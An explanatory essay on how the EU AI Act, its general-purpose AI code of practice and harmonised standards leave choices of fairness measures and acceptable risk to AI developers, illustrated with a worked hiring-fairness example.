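# Whether Mandated Risk Management Leaves the Choice of AI Values to Developers

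## How a risk-management process works and where values enter it

Risk management means working out in advance how an activity could cause harm, judging how likely and how serious the harm would be, and acting on that judgement. The law has long required it of food producers and chemical plants. Several recent texts extend this practice to AI developers, the firms that build AI models and systems. The main ones are the EU's AI Act of 2024, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53. Each sets out a process and leaves much of its content to the firm. Critics say this lets firms decide questions of value that belong to the public, while defenders think a rule about process is the right one for a democracy. Judging between these views requires knowing what the process involves.

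### Rules about techniques, results and management

A prescriptive rule requires or bans a particular technique. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems, which might well fail because a system can pick up much the same information from postcodes. A performance rule sets a measured result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a car's brakes must pass the same test whether or not AI helps to work them. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan, look for problems, write procedures for dealing with them and keep records, sometimes with an outside audit, but it does not fix the technique or the result.

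Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review) that AI suits management-based rules because its uses vary so much. No regulator knows enough to tell every firm how to build its system. Coglianese asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?", because a performance rule needs a result that the regulator can state precisely and check, and words like "fair" and "safe" are much too vague for that.

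Sometimes nobody outside the firm has the engineering knowledge to write a good test. At other times that knowledge would not help, because people disagree about what result they want. A management-based rule leaves both problems to the firm, and it is easy to overlook that the firm has been left to settle the disagreement as well.

### The steps and the choices in them

*Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that any organisation can use, outlines the general process. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most capable models, gives a more detailed version for AI. The order and vocabulary differ slightly, but in both the firm identifies risks, estimates them, sets criteria for accepting them, reduces them, decides whether to proceed, monitors what happens, and repeats the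 process.

Some decisions in this process are value choices, meaning that facts alone cannot settle them. The developer may have to choose which harms count, what a contested value such as fairness means, how much risk is acceptable, and how the system should behave in situations the law does not cover. The remaining decisions are about technique, and evidence can show, at least in principle, which technique better serves an agreed aim.

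A developer may identify risks by searching incident databases, reading the research literature or interviewing experts. The search is a matter of technique, but what goes on the list depends on which harms count. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", without specifying whose objectives. The AI Act more narrowly ties risk to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but these terms still leave much open to interpretation. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) doubt that developers left to themselves will list harms to society at large. One of their examples is the "chilling effect", when people stop using a digital service because they cannot tell how it will process their data or judge them. Another is the way a product distributes its risks between better-off and disadvantaged groups.

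Developers also have to interpret contested values at this point, because a developer that lists "privacy" needs some idea of what losing it would look like. Orwat and colleagues note that the usual metrics define privacy as anonymity or secrecy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has read a closely related right more broadly, so that it also protects people's freedom to act and to form their own identity. A system that infers someone's emotional state from data it keeps confidential would protect privacy in the narrow sense, but perhaps not in the broader one.

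In the estimation step, the developer combines the probability of a harm with its severity, using tests, simulations or past data. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that this involves a good deal of judgement, even though it looks like the most technical step. The judgement starts with choosing which event to count. If a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation in a million, the risk per conversation is tiny, but over a year with ten million conversations at least one such harm is almost certain. Both figures are correct, but they suggest very different levels of concern.

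The probability of a harm is also hard to estimate when little is known about it. If a harm has never occurred in the data, one school of statistics puts its probability at zero, while another starts from a prior estimate above zero. A cautious developer can also use the top of the plausible range, and a less cautious one the bottom. How much caution to apply is partly a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, though it will appear in the report as a statistical method. Severity is also hard to measure. Money works tolerably well as a unit for damage to property but poorly for damage to free expression. Harms can be ranked on a coarse scale instead, but someone still has to judge where each one belongs.

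Risk assessment also has to combine probability and severity. The standard method is to multiply them, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm scored at 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of a harm scored at a million both come to 1. Anyone who thinks the second case is worse will want to consider severity before probability, and Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as taking this approach. They warn of "risk hacking" if developers choose the method. A firm could, for example, collect little data, observe no harm, and report a risk of zero.

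Developers use acceptance criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Setting these criteria is the least technical step in the process. In workplace safety, research can often show the exposure at which a chemical begins to injure people, and a limit can be based on that. Orwat and colleagues point out that there is no such dose-response curve for fundamental rights. Research can explain why a system discriminates, but it cannot determine how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. The answer also depends on the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, whereas criminal courts worry more about convicting the innocent.

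Official guidance mostly does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and calls for organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no established guidelines exist. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for AI has yet specified acceptable risk in measurable terms. A developer can state its own criterion in numbers, which makes the criterion easier to check, but the developer still chooses the number.

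If a risk fails the test, the developer tries to reduce it. The European Commission lists measures such as cleaning the training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, giving access to vetted users first, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Choosing between two filters that block the same material is a technical matter, but choosing which material to block is often a decision about how the system should behave where the law sets no rule. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses also refuses those from medical researchers, and experiments cannot determine how much lost research a given gain in safety is worth. Developers set out such choices in the model specification that the code calls for, which states the principles a model should follow and how it should rank them. Lawmakers could make some of these choices instead. For example, Coglianese and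 Crum imagine a rule requiring chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

Some risk, usually called residual risk, nearly always remains after these measures. How much remains depends partly on effort. More testing finds more faults but costs more money, so a developer's choice of when to stop testing partly reflects how much risk it will accept.

The developer then decides whether to proceed by comparing the residual risk with its criteria, which should be simple if the criteria are precise. If a criterion is as vague as "reasonable", the developer must again decide what risk is acceptable, this time with a finished product it would like to sell. Orwat and colleagues expect firms in this position to improve a system until it meets the level they have set, and seldom to ask whether to use AI for the task at all.

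Developers monitor a system after release through techniques such as user feedback, incident reports and usage logs. They again choose which harms count when they set up this monitoring, because they mostly learn about the harms they have arranged to hear about. NIST observes that the people an AI system harms are not always its users. For example, the users of a recruitment tool are employers, whose feedback will contain some information about bad hires but next to nothing about good applicants whom the tool turned away.

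### A hiring system

Recruitment involves a value choice that engineering cannot remove. The danger of bias is real. Coglianese and Crum cite an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, having learned from past data in which men heavily outnumbered women.

A hypothetical system screens 500 applicants from each of two groups, of whom 250 are qualified in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, it selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it selects are qualified. By these two measures, it looks even-handed. The last column shows what happens if the developer raises one of B's error rates to match A's.

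| | Group A | Group B | Group B, error raised to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified and selected | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Unqualified applicants | 250 | 400 | 400 |
| Unqualified but selected | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the unqualified wrongly passed | 20% | 5% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to be selected as one from B. If the developer equalises the two rates by raising the rate in B to 20%, only half of those selected from B are qualified. Even if the looser screen also found all 100 of B's qualified applicants, that share would be only 56%. Cutting the rate in A to 5% does no better, because either the qualified share of those selected from A rises to 94%, against 80% in B, or the system finds only a fifth of A's qualified applicants.

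The conflict follows from a formula in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified, PPV for the qualified share of those selected, FNR for the share of qualified people the system misses, and FPR for the share of unqualified people it wrongly passes. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

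For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Better data can reduce the errors, but if *p* differs between the groups, the other three quantities cannot all be equal across the groups unless the system never selects anyone unqualified.

Chouldechova derived the result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed the score, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so a score that was equally reliable for both groups could not also have equal error rates for them.

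One could also ask for equal selection rates, which Chouldechova thinks well suited to employment. The hiring system selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To bring B up to 50%, it would have to select 250 people from a group with only 100 qualified members. An employer who has to interview everyone selected will probably care most about the share of selected people who are qualified, while applicants may care more about their own chances. Which of these equalities matters most depends on what fairness means, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

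Existing law narrows the options but leaves more than one open. Meding explains in *It's complicated* (2025) that "fairness" is not a specific legal term in the EU, and the nearest equivalent is non-discrimination. EU law forbids treating someone less favourably because of, say, ethnic origin. It also forbids neutral-looking criteria that put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them by a legitimate aim and appropriate means, which must be judged case by case. The AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so its risk-management rule, Article 9, applies to the developer. But a duty to manage discrimination risk does not specify which equality to keep. This tempts firms to report whichever measure makes their system look fair, which Meding calls "fairness hacking".

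### The charge and the reply

Orwat and colleagues argue that the AI Act leaves developers, along with standards bodies and certifiers, to decide how far a product may encroach on fundamental rights. They say that courts and legislatures normally make such decisions with the public interest in view, whereas a company weighs the rights against its own profits.

Defenders reply that citizens reasonably disagree about fairness and acceptable risk, and that a law requiring a careful process avoids imposing one group's answer on everybody. Orwat and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a single fairness measure for all AI systems would favour one idea of justice and undermine the others.

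## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans some practices, applies Article 9 and related duties to a list of high-risk uses, and requires much less of almost everything else. The legislature therefore made some value choices itself, and critics and defenders disagree about the ones it left to developers.

The bans already apply, but the high-risk duties do not. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states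 had been slow to set up their authorities. They did not change the text of Article 9. The duties therefore have no enforcement record yet, and one will build up slowly, because a system already on the market when they begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so the developer of a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without an Article 9 process. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

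### What the legislature settled

The Act's clearest value choices are the prohibitions in Article 5. They cover manipulative systems, social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time face recognition by police in public places. The 2026 amendment added systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A developer cannot justify a prohibited system by weighing its profits against the harm and judging the remaining risk acceptable.

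Even here, the developer keeps some of the judgement. The new bans apply to a general image generator, which was not designed to make such images, only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The developer has to decide how much reduction is sufficient, and so how much risk is acceptable, before any authority does.

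The legislature also chose which uses count as high-risk. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A recruitment software firm cannot avoid the risk-management duty by deciding that unfair selection is a minor problem.

The Act settles much of the question of which harms count. Article 1 ties fundamental rights to the Charter, the EU's bill of rights, and expressly includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer of a hiring tool therefore cannot leave discrimination off its list of harms. But the Charter does not specify error rates, so the developer can still choose between fairness measures.

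### Article 9, clause by clause

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text, requires a documented process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from the system's intended use. The developer must also estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, evaluate any other risks found in data collected after release, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures.

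The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the developer intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The developer therefore largely decides which uses it must examine for risks, although a firm that advertises a tool for ranking applicants cannot describe it in the manual as a filing aid. The clause on misuse also covers uses that the firm did not intend but could have predicted. The Act is less clear about whether the developer must act on the risks of misuse. The clause that requires measures refers back only to risks from intended use, while a later paragraph refers to reducing every risk the developer has identified and evaluated. A cautious developer will assume that it has to act on misuse as well.

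Article 9(3) then limits the article to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through adequate technical information. Suppose most large employers in a region buy the same screening tool. An applicant whom it misjudges loses access to most of the jobs there, and much of that harm comes from the tool's market share. Its developer could plausibly argue that neither a redesign nor a better manual would help much. It makes sense not to hold a firm responsible for what it cannot affect, but on a literal reading, Article 9 excludes any risk that the developer cannot reasonably reduce in these ways, even from the acceptance test and however serious the risk is. The harms to society at large that Orwat and colleagues worry about seem especially likely to be excluded.

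Article 9(5) sets the test for acceptable risk. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that will use the system. These measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The test applies to the residual risk of each hazard and to the overall residual risk, since small risks can add up to a large one.

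The sentence does not specify who judges. The developer must run the process, so it judges first, and the article gives it no criterion and does not require it to consult the people who bear the risk. The developer of the hypothetical hiring system, which turns away one qualified applicant in five, would have to decide whether that rate is low enough. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has conducted interviews on the separate question of how well firms recognise that a figure like this involves rights.

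Two later paragraphs of Article 9 constrain the developer somewhat. The developer must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which should stop it from changing the standard for passing after seeing the results. That removes one opportunity for what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking, although the developer still picks both the metric and the threshold. The developer must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 does not specify what should follow from this.

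### How the acceptance test was drafted

Article 9(5) is vague partly because of a disagreement about whether developers should openly weigh risks against costs. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), written during the negotiations, gives the fullest account of this disagreement.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". It took the phrase from EU law on medical devices but left out that law's definition, which lets a manufacturer stop when further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Without the definition, the phrase sets no obvious stopping point, because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

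The regulation of medical devices had already shown what could go wrong. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk-management standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, and ISO then clarified that in Europe they had to reduce every risk without regard to economic considerations. The association of bodies that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. In Fraser and Bello y Villarino's view, firms kept weighing costs but stopped showing their reasoning.

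Parliament's amendments of June 2023, by contrast, required that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that developers weigh measures against a system's benefits. Courts have long judged reasonableness in negligence cases by considering how likely and severe a harm would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would interfere with a useful activity. A very low speed limit would prevent many road deaths, but it would also make cars nearly useless. The same reasoning can count against a product, because a system's dangers may outweigh its benefits even after its developer has taken every technically feasible precaution.

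Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise a serious objection to their own preference. Judges find it hard to weigh rights against social benefits, even though they have constitutional authority to do so. Engineers have no such authority, and their employer gains if they resolve doubts in favour of the less expensive option. The two scholars think the objection can be met if the law favours caution, for example by excusing developers from a precaution only when its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Regulators and affected groups would also need a say in what counts as acceptable. Parliament's text partly met this second condition by requiring developers to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

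| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing measures against benefits | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |

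The final text uses Parliament's softer wording on design and omits the clauses that would have made the weighing visible. It also follows the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in covering only risks that developers can reasonably reduce. The word "reasonably" therefore remains in the clause on which risks count but was removed from the clause on how much risk is acceptable.

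A developer can still take costs into account by arguing that it could not reasonably reduce a certain risk, or by relying on Article 9(4), which refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. It must document the process, so an authority that asks for the file should find some trace of the decision. But Article 9 does not require the developer to state what it traded for what. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's case for reasonableness therefore gives little support to the final version, which leaves developers room to weigh costs without the two conditions that were supposed to make this legitimate.

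### Developers that classify and assess themselves

Before these rules apply, the developer decides whether its system is high-risk. *Article 6*, in the Commission's text, allows the developer to take a system out of the high-risk class, even in a listed area such as employment, if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

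A program that converts CVs to a common format probably qualifies for the exemption. One that scores applicants almost certainly does not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU data-protection law means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone. A tool that summarises each CV for a recruiter is a harder case. It only prepares an assessment, but what it leaves out may decide who gets an interview, and judging whether that risk is "significant" is partly a value choice.

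A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on 19 May. The Commission can also change the four conditions by delegated act, so it can reduce the developer's discretion without reopening the whole law.

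A developer must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under the Commission's text of *Article 43*, the developer does this by "internal control", with no outsider involved, in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. Under Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its design process matches that documentation.

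Biometric systems are the exception, because their developers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, technical specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which often involves such a body. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors are available.

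Outside assessment would make it harder for a developer to skip steps or hide results, but it would do less to limit the developer's choice of values. An assessor can check that the developer set an acceptance criterion, applied it and kept the evidence. Neither Article 9 nor Article 43 gives the assessor a different criterion to use instead.

### Who can overrule the developer

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can overrule the developer at several points. Under Article 80, in the text published by activeMind.legal, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a claim of exemption must re-examine it. If the system is high-risk, the authority must order the developer to bring it into compliance. Under Article 79, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, an authority must evaluate any system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk to health,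 safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists powers to see documentation, data sets and source code, to request corrective measures, and to impose penalties. Authorities can also have a system withdrawn, which stops further supply, or recalled, which takes it out of use.

Article 82 is the most important of these provisions for the question of who chooses. According to the Commission's summary of *Article 82*, an authority may find that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or the public interest, and it then requires corrective action within a set time. A developer could follow every step of Article 9, judge the residual risk acceptable in good faith, and have a public authority decide otherwise. This counts against the charge that the Act gives developers the final say.

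Oversight by an authority is only a partial answer, because the authority comes in late and sees few cases. It needs a reason to investigate, and the Commission calls complaints from individuals an essential contribution to enforcement. Someone hurt by a faulty machine knows about the harm, but a rejected applicant rarely knows what score the software gave, let alone whether equally qualified people from another group did better. In most cases the developer's judgement will stand because nobody has questioned it. When an authority does step in, it has no official level of acceptable risk to apply either, so authorities in different member states may reach different conclusions about the same product.

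Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can help find these cases. The 2026 amendment confirms their right to see information and documents under the Act when they need them for their work. They now request this material from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the developer if necessary. They can still approach the developer directly where other laws give them that power.

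The amendment also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office can inspect premises, question staff, fine a developer and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also accept commitments that a developer offers during an investigation and make them binding. In a dispute about residual risk, the developer and the Office might in effect negotiate the acceptable level. The Office would have to publish the main content of its decision, so the public would learn roughly what level of risk was accepted.

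### Harmonised standards and their critics

The Act's drafters expected technical standards to supply much of what Article 9 leaves out. European standards bodies write these standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows that standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

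The work falls to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe standards bodies as made up mainly of people from the technology industry, with little experience of human rights. Large companies can send teams of experts. Academics and civil society groups often struggle to find the time and money to take part, and eligibility rules exclude some of them.

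Critics object that standards bodies have no mandate to decide how much interference with a right is tolerable, because, unlike legislatures, they do not answer to voters. Critics also doubt these bodies' expertise, because standards usually govern the engineering of products and processes, while a conflict between privacy and public safety calls for a different kind of judgement. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC proposed that a new scrutiny board inside the Commission, with expertise well beyond engineering, examine draft standards. The Commission would decide whether the drafts respect the Charter.

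Defenders can reply that the standards are voluntary and that public bodies have control both before and after they are drafted. The Commission writes the request for standards, and in this case it asked for civil society involvement and expertise in fundamental rights. It can also restrict the legal effect of a standard it finds inadequate, or issue its own common specifications. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who share the critics' doubts, accept that some division of labour between public and private bodies is inevitable in such a technical field, and they look for ways to improve it.

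Standards are voluntary, but a small developer without a legal department will nearly always follow them because doing so brings a presumption of compliance. The EU put off the duties for most high-risk uses by sixteen months, largely because the standards were not ready, which also suggests that the standards are not optional in practice. The Commission's control is a better reply than the claim that standards are voluntary, provided that the Commission uses it to examine questions of rights.

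CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286, on quality management, as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The standard covers organisational matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

The relevant standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, on risk management, which is still a draft. The committee submitted it to national bodies in May 2026, and the German body, DIN (2026), took public comments until 11 November. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes the draft as covering risks to rights as well as to health and safety, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. According to the newsletter, the draft also includes methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk.

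CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft submitted for comment, requires developers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This applies to fundamental rights as much as to physical injury. An annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, but the draft assigns that evaluation to the developer.

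In doing so, the developer must consider the "state of the art", which the draft defines as what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that such a definition tends to lead developers to follow the largest firms' practices. They cited Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted so that it would not fall behind OpenAI. If the leading firms lower their standards for commercial reasons, the accepted standard of good practice may also fall.

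The critics had feared that standards bodies would decide how much risk to rights society should bear. In this draft, the committee leaves that decision to the developer. This is defensible because the committee has no mandate to decide, and people who deny its authority can hardly complain that it has not set the level. Their complaint has to be with the legislature and the Commission, which do have the authority. The Commission could still set the level, either through common specifications or through the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that the Act requires it to write.

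## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do tasks as different as drafting a cover letter and debugging software, so the AI Act cannot classify it by use as it does hiring tools. The Act gives every developer of such a model duties on documentation and copyright. For the most capable models, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to models at this level), report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, while Article 9 does not yet apply. Article 55 gives little detail on how to carry them out, and a code of practice supplies it.

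### A voluntary code with legal effects

The code is not legally binding by itself. In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission describes it as guidance that does not add to the Act's obligations. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign have the same duties but must show compliance in another way. Signing also makes supervision more predictable, because the Commission's AI Office then focuses on whether the developer follows the code. Much of the code consists of commitments to write a policy and follow it, so the Office will often hold a developer to a policy that the developer wrote.

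Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the code between 2024 and 2025. They held three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate. Public bodies therefore had a larger part in writing and approving the code than they usually have in a technical standard, although no parliament voted on it.

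The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

The safety chapter concerns only a few of these companies. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the European Commission's final text, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the rules to the most advanced models.

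### Which harms count

Developers have the least freedom in choosing which harms to consider. Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

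A signatory cannot drop one of these risks because its managers find it far-fetched or awkward. This already makes a difference, since OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks in its own framework in April 2025, three months before the final code required signatories to address manipulation.

Appendix 1.1 is broader and weaker. It covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, concentrated power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The developer must draw on these examples when it lists risks that could be systemic. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, mainly by asking whether each is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

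This test can determine whether a developer treats discrimination in hiring as a systemic risk. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to rank applicants, and it consistently underrates older people. The impact is large and spreads with each new customer. But a much weaker model could have the same bias, so the developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out, however many people it affects. A more cautious developer could reason that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities because employers only hand the whole job to a very capable model. The code gives this reasoning some support by listing discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk.

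If the first developer leaves discrimination out, the chapter does not require it to set any limit on that risk. Article 9 will eventually cover new recruitment tools built on the model, but its duties fall on the company that supplies the tool, which may know very little about how the model works.

The AI Office would at least be able to see the omission. Before release, a signatory must send the Office a Model Report documenting its assessment, including how it identified risks of this broader kind. The signatory must also take account of relevant information from the Office and from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. If either had warned about discrimination, the omission would be harder to defend.

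### The dispute of March 2025

The division into two lists caused a public dispute during the drafting. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy out of the compulsory list. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that assessing these risks had become voluntary. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code of practice to narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. They challenged both the developers' new freedom to decide whether such risks mattered and the right of appointed experts to grant it.

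The Act supports the lawmakers' position well. Its definition of systemic risk covers harmful effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and its preamble mentions democratic processes and discriminatory content. A reader of those passages would expect the code to take such harms seriously.

The drafters relied on another part of the same definition. In their statement on the final text, the chairs referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and took the core of the definition to be that a systemic risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. They were arguing to limit the number of companies covered, not answering the letter, but the same reading explains the shorter list. Help with building a biological weapon becomes more dangerous as models improve, while even quite simple software can discriminate. Appendix 1.4 also cites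 international approaches, which the Act required the drafters to take into account.

The text gives some support to both readings, because a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities and can be a harm to rights. The drafters' reading justifies testing whether each risk is specific to those capabilities. It explains less well why the drafters themselves applied this test to manipulation, which weaker models can also carry out, but left developers to apply it to discrimination.

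The final code kept the shorter list, so the lawmakers lost on their main point. But signatories must still consider the other risks and explain to the AI Office how they did so. The entry on manipulation also mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights. An election deepfake campaign would probably fall under it, but a biased credit score would not.

The Commission has since described the rules in a way that is closer to the lawmakers' view. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" directly after the four compulsory risks, as an example of the large-scale harm that developers must address. A developer that finds no systemic risk to rights should therefore expect questions, though the announcement gives no criterion for deciding who is right.

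### What the contested terms mean

The four compulsory risks also need interpretation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A political party might have a model write a different message to every voter, each one true but focused on whatever worries that voter most. The party's opponents might well call this manipulation, though the party would call it canvassing. The code draws attention to cases in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence, which helps a little, but the developer still has to decide what its tests will count as manipulation.

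Loss of control raises a similar difficulty. The code lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate sources of risk, but the two aims can conflict. For example, a landlord may want a model to write lawful but cruel letters to a sick tenant, which would go against values that many people hold. The code gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of bad values but does not otherwise specify whose values the model should match.

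### How much risk is acceptable

Under Article 9, a developer can judge the remaining risk acceptable without explaining why it drew the line there. The code is stricter, because Measure 4.1 requires signatories to describe their acceptance criteria in a safety framework and justify how using them ensures that each systemic risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. One tier might be the ability to guide someone without scientific training through making a known virus.

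Tiers of this sort are easier to test than a probability of disaster, but they specify only what the model can do and leave out how often anyone will be harmed. The code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them express the result as a word such as "moderate". A signatory can therefore follow every measure without stating how many deaths it would tolerate, or with what probability.

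The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users might bypass. The developer again chooses the size of the margin, as long as it is "appropriate".

Measure 4.2 makes the criteria binding on the developer that wrote them. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In principle, a signatory could train a model at great expense and then have to keep it off the market because it fails the signatory's own criteria. Article 9 has no equally explicit rule about stopping.

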